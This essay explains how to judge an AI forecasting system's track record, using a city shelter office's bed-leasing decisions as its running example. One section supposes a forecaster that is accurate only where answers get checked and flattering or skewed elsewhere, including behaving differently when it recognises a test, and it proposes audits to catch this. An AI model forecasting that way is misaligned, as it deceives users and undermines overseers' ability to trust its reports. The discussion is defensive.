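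A longer record of the same kind wouldn't have prevented most of these failures. Another twenty years of company ratings would not have been evidence about mortgage ratings, and an oracle can keep giving ambiguous answers for centuries. An AI forecaster could fail in any of these ways. For example, its record might come from forecasting elections and share prices when the question is about shelter beds.

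These cases are famous because the forecasters failed, so they can't show how often forecasters with good records go wrong. People rarely write about forecasts that keep being right, such as tide tables. Six failures would be an excellent result if ten thousand forecasters had good records, but alarming if only ten did.

### Why people believe lucky forecasters

People will pay for predictions after a short lucky streak, even when they know that skill is impossible. In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015) had people bet on five tosses of a fair coin. Each person also had five envelopes containing predictions, and could pay to open one before a toss or open it for free afterward. The researchers had split the predictions between heads and tails in every round, so some people were certain to see several correct ones in a row. Many of those people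 started paying to see the next prediction before the toss.

In *When Transparency Fails* (2024), Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang repeated the experiment with 750 students in Singapore. In the standard version, 22% of students paid after two correct predictions in a row, 27% after three and 36% after four. Among students who first saw a diagram of how the researchers had filled the envelopes, 12% paid after three and 16% after four. Only about a dozen students in each version saw four correct predictions in a row, so the figures for four are rough.

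Knowing where the predictions came from mostly protected people. Knowing that coins are random didn't, and statistical skill didn't seem to help either, since people who did well on a statistics test in the 2015 experiment were just as likely to pay. The shelter staff may therefore learn more by asking how the vendor came to show them this particular record than by taking a course in probability.

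Correctly predicting a dramatic event is especially impressive, but it is also especially misleading because it can be a sign of poor judgment. Denrell and Fang showed this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, using a formal model, two lab experiments and forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) explains that the economic forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. But people saw forecasters who had made one or two spectacular contrarian calls as the real experts, even though those forecasters were wrong more often than not.

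Suppose inflation surges in 5 of 100 quarters. A cautious forecaster gives a surge a 5% chance every quarter and never seems to see one coming. A bold forecaster gives a 60% chance in 40 of the quarters, including four of the five with a surge, and 0% in the rest. After most surges, journalists will want to interview the bold forecaster. But the cautious forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.048 compared with 0.146 (lower is better).

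Warning people that someone has picked the examples doesn't help much. In an experiment in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, participants saw successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, and then bet on a new company. Those who had seen the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a company founded by a dropout, even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased.

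People also take confidence as a sign of accuracy. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, describe earlier research by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people who never learned the right answers trusted advisers more when the advisers confidently agreed with them. This is sensible for people who are usually right themselves, but it works badly with a superhuman forecaster, which adds accuracy only when it disagrees with them.

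Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from an AI adviser's record. In one experiment, students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. For some students, the model argued for the right answer in the first four conversations, and for others it argued for the wrong one. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of.

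| Did students see the right answers after each conversation? | Persuaded by a model that had been right four times | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong four times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. The record affected students' trust only when somebody showed them the answers. In that case, a perfect record helped the model talk two thirds of them out of something they knew, even though four questions are far too few to justify that much trust.

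A later experiment compared AI and human advisers. An AI model persuaded 90% of people after giving four right answers, and 55% after giving two right and two wrong. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, so a good record helped the AI much more. The experiment used reasoning puzzles, not forecasts, and the models were instructed to be as persuasive as possible, which is presumably not true of a vendor's system.

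Without a track record, people have some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants who disagreed with an AI system switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong.

Conversation itself seems to be part of the problem. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with the confident students, a conversation with the model persuaded 42% of them, while a bare statement of its answer persuaded 17%. The shelter office can talk to its forecaster every day, but it learns only once a winter how many beds it needed. Unless the staff track its accuracy on questions that are settled sooner, their trust will depend mostly on how convincing it sounds.

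## Deciding how far to rely on a good record

Suppose the vendor's system has a long and complete record, and an outsider scored it and found that the system clearly beat the shelter office's spreadsheet. The office knows that the system was accurate on past questions, but its accuracy about next winter's beds depends on how closely that question resembles the ones in the record.

### When a record carries over

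A record supports a new forecast if the kind of question, the time horizon, the version of the system and the incentives are all roughly the same as they were for the forecasts in the record. Any of these can change without the vendor mentioning it.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander thinks it would be foolish to doubt AI forecasters on elections, wars and prices, where they have answered thousands of questions, but he is much less sure about long-term, society-wide or very strange events. Skill varies even among ordinary subjects. A Preseen bot beat every human in a Metaculus contest about finance, but one of the company's bots struggled in the general summer Cup. To judge whether a new question is of the same kind, it helps to ask where the forecaster's past accuracy came from, because skill at reading market prices, for example, won't help with a question about shelter beds.

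The horizon matters too, since accuracy a week ahead is weak evidence about a lease that the office must sign in September.

Model versions go out of date quickly, and so do bad records. In 2025 de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but a year later he thought they were close. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus estimated that a good program around the model is worth nine months of progress in the model itself, so a vendor that switches to a cheaper program could lose that much accuracy without changing the model.

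A vendor's incentives often change once a customer signs a contract. During a contest the vendor gains from accuracy, but under a three-year contract it also gains from using less computing time on each forecast. A forecaster judged by its score also has a reason to study the details of a question's wording, which may have little to do with what the user wants to know.

### The 5% forecast

Forecasters with good general records have done badly at predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. He says that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven math problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and humans had solved one of them. Alexander doesn't name the forecasters or quote their question.

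AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems within months. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down, with a version that a computer can check. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs the next day, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

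If the question was simply whether AI would do it in 2026, the 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.9025, where 1 is the worst possible. Under stricter wording, the same forecast could score 0.0025.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, a stricter question. They estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. A solution counts only once the Clay Institute accepts it, which can't happen until two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2% for 2027 because of this rule. A proof published in 2026 can't qualify in time, so his forecast will almost certainly score very well. But it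 would have badly misled anyone who read it as the chance of AI doing such mathematics by 2027.

Forecasters were less dismissive over longer horizons. For 2030, the median was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters, and Mayland said 40%. For 2040, the median expert said 60% (Tetlock and Karger, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave 26.5% for a solution before 2030, but that question requires the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof that a mathematician found with Claude might not count.

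### One miss and a run of misses

One such miss proves little. Even if 5% is the right probability for each of 20 unrelated events, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen, and people will talk about that one instead of the other forecasts. The forecasters also couldn't have known about the system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, because its training began in late August, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI set it to work on the six open problems on September 1, and even then, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

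A run of misses in one direction is harder to attribute to chance, because chance errors should fall on both sides. If a forecaster is unbiased, about half of the outcomes should be above its median forecasts. If it is biased so that 80% of outcomes are above the median, one such outcome favors bias over no bias by only 1.6 to 1 (80% against 50%), but eight out of eight favor it by 43 to 1.

That calculation treats the eight forecasts as independent, but forecasts about AI in the same year mostly depend on the same trend. With a correlation of 0.4, the eight count as about two independent forecasts, and the odds fall below 3 to 1. Misses spread over several years would be much stronger evidence.

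Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares his own and other people's forecasts with what happened. Epoch AI did the same for 421 people who answered a survey about 2025. Here are some of the results:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard mathematics problems solved (FrontierMath), end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% |
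| The same, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Software faults fixed (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | 88% (survey median) | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity tasks solved (Cybench), end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (survey median) | $30.4 billion |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
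| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% (survey median) | about 0.6% |

Most of the large errors are underestimates of AI, and the worst of these are in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

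Alexander reports that some experts see no special problem with forecasting AI, and there is a reasonable case for their view. People remember the surprises, but plenty of forecasts turned out well. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at 32 milestones that 352 AI scientists had tried to date in 2016 and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. Forecasters have also overestimated progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says some of its own staff, who ranked high in the 2025 survey, expected faster progress on two benchmarks than occurred. All four failed predictions on AI Forecast Ledger overestimated the pace of progress, such as one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment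 or economic growth yet.

The misses since 2025 still look like more than bad luck, because Todd can explain many of his own. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected a benchmark score that had risen from 2% to 4% to later rise from 10% to 12%, when steady progress would have doubled it to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes. This suggests that the bias is real and can be corrected, and that a forecaster's record on AI questions is a better guide to its AI forecasts than its record on elections. It doesn't justify replacing a forecast of 5% with whatever number the user prefers.

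### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecaster with enough followers could build a good record partly by influencing events. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI tried the Millennium Problems after hearing rumors that someone had already solved two of them. Belief that a breakthrough was close helped to produce one, and a confident public forecast could do the same.

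Some forecasters have direct control over what they forecast. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Problem. Mayland gave this statement more weight than anything else in his own forecast. The timing was roughly right, although another company solved one first. But an executive can spend money to make such a forecast come true, so a good record on his own company's plans is weak evidence that his other forecasts will be accurate.

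The proof that honesty earns the best expected Brier score also fails when a forecast influences the event, because it assumes the forecaster can't change the event's chance. Suppose depositors at a shaky bank read a forecast of whether it will fail. The bank has a 20% chance of failing if the forecaster says 0% and an 80% chance if the forecaster says 100%, and the chance rises linearly in between. The only forecast that is still correct after people hear it is 50%, which has an expected score of 0.25. Saying 0% or 100% gives an expected score of 0.20, which is better. The scoring rule therefore rewards the forecaster for pushing the bank toward either survival or failure.

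Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues proved in 2023 that this is a general problem with proper scoring rules. They found that if the forecaster's influence is limited, some rules for yes-or-no questions can bring the best report as close as desired to a forecast that stays correct after people hear it. They also showed that no rule can do this for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

A buyer can test whether a system's forecasts influence outcomes by keeping some of them sealed until the questions resolve. If the system is just as accurate on the sealed forecasts as on similar published ones, such influence doesn't explain its record.

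### Accurate only where someone checks

A forecaster could also be honest about every question that will resolve but misleading about the few important ones that won't, such as the effect of a housing policy over 30 years. It could do this without planning to deceive anyone. Developers can train a system for accuracy on questions with known outcomes, but for other questions they may have only people's opinions of its answers, so it could learn to give answers that people like.

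A good average score can hide such distortions even when the questions resolve. If a forecaster shifts one forecast in 50 by 20 percentage points, its average Brier score worsens by only 0.02 × 0.2² = 0.0008. Even a tester with an honest copy of the system for comparison could need nearly 10,000 questions to detect that reliably.

Alexander argues in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that users don't have to treat AI forecasters as adversaries, because the forecasters aren't after anyone's money. That seems fair for forecasts about shelter beds. It is a less safe assumption for a forecast about AI regulation if the forecaster runs on a model from a company that the regulation would affect. Alexander also suggests that AI forecasters could become AI's "opinion layer". People would certify the method that forecasts best, then let it answer controversial questions that AI companies now avoid,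 but nobody could check many of those answers.

The office needs other evidence for such questions. It can include some questions that look impossible to check but whose answers it will learn privately, for example from unpublished city records. If the system does worse on these than on equally hard questions that are obviously part of a test, something is wrong. The office can also ask the same question from several accounts, one apparently belonging to a landlord and another to a charity, and see whether the forecast changes. It can compare forecasts from systems made by companies with opposing interests. An outside auditor with access to the system could also read its hidden instructions, find out what its training rewarded, and look inside the model for signs that it recognizes tests. A system might still pass all these checks and mislead the office, but it would have fewer ways to do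 so.

### Acting on a forecast that is probably reliable

With a $50,000 lease and a $250,000 shortage, as in the earlier example, the office should lease if the chance of a shortage is above 20%. Say the system gives 10%, while the base rate is 30%. The staff think there is an 80% chance that the system's number deserves to be taken at face value. Otherwise they would ignore it and use the base rate. Their own estimate should then be

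0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

Not leasing has an expected cost of 14% of $250,000, or $35,000, so the office should not lease. If the staff trusted the system only 40%, their estimate would be 22%, the expected cost would be $55,000, and they should lease. The decision changes at 50% trust, so they don't need to settle whether the right figure is 75% or 85%.

When the stakes are higher, the office needs much more trust in the system before relying on it. Suppose a shortage in extreme cold would cost $2.5 million, so that leasing makes sense above a 2% chance, and the system forecasts 1%. With 80% trust, the office's estimate is 6.8%, and the expected cost of not leasing is $170,000. The office would need about 97% trust to safely skip the lease, and few records justify that much.

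A good record is useful even to a mayor who faces this decision for only one winter, just as a patient who will have only one operation does well to choose the surgeon with the better results on similar patients. A forecaster with an excellent average over hundreds of other questions may be poor at the rare, severe cases, but the mayor's other advisers may be too, and usually nobody has scored them. The mayor still shouldn't take the forecast at face value. When a mistake would be ruinous, no later success can make up for it, so even a small doubt about the forecaster can justify paying for protection.

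### Five questions for an ordinary user

Someone with an $8 forecast and no research budget can ask:

1. Has this version, or one very like it, answered at least several dozen questions on this subject and at this horizon that have since resolved?
2. Did it beat a base rate or market price that I could have looked up for free?
3. Did someone other than the vendor keep the score?
4. Could anyone gain from my believing this number, or could the forecast itself change what happens?
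5. What will it cost me if the forecast is wrong, and can I reverse the decision?

If the answers to the first three questions are yes and nobody stands to gain from the forecast, it is good enough for decisions that are inexpensive or easy to reverse. If the record is good but covers a different subject or horizon, the user should move only part of the way from the base rate toward the forecast. Without an independent record, the forecast is mainly useful as a list of facts to look up. In every case, the user should consult a second source before making a decision that is both expensive and irreversible.

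It is best to answer the first four questions before seeing the forecaster's number. Alexander rejected his AI forecasters' numbers for an AI treaty after seeing them, and his reason would be more convincing if he had written it down beforehand.

### Four stages for an institution

The shelter office can afford to be more careful, and it can increase its reliance in stages:

1. *Private trial.* The office runs the test of about 70 questions of its own against its spreadsheet, and sets the pass mark first. With a σ of 0.15, an average lead of 0.035 in Brier score would be statistically significant.
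2. *Sealed comparison with current practice.* For a season, staff write down their own probabilities and make their decisions as usual, while the city clerk keeps the system's forecasts sealed. Afterward the office scores the staff, the system and the average of the two. It also works out which decisions the system would have changed, and what that would have saved or cost, because extra accuracy is worth nothing to the office if every decision stays the same.
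3. *Limited use.* The system now guides small decisions that the office can reverse, such as where to send an outreach van, with a limit on the total loss. The office also decides in advance what would make it stop, for example a skeptic's play-money dollar growing to $20.
4. *Wider use, with rechecks.* After each model update, the new version goes back to the sealed comparison if its forecasts differ from the old one's by more than a few points. If the vendor has already withdrawn the old version, the office can compare the new one's answers with forecasts it saved the week before.

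Staff should keep writing their own forecasts for a random sample of questions, even after the system's record has justified wider use. Otherwise they will lose practice, and in a few years the office will have no recent human forecasts to compare with the next version's.
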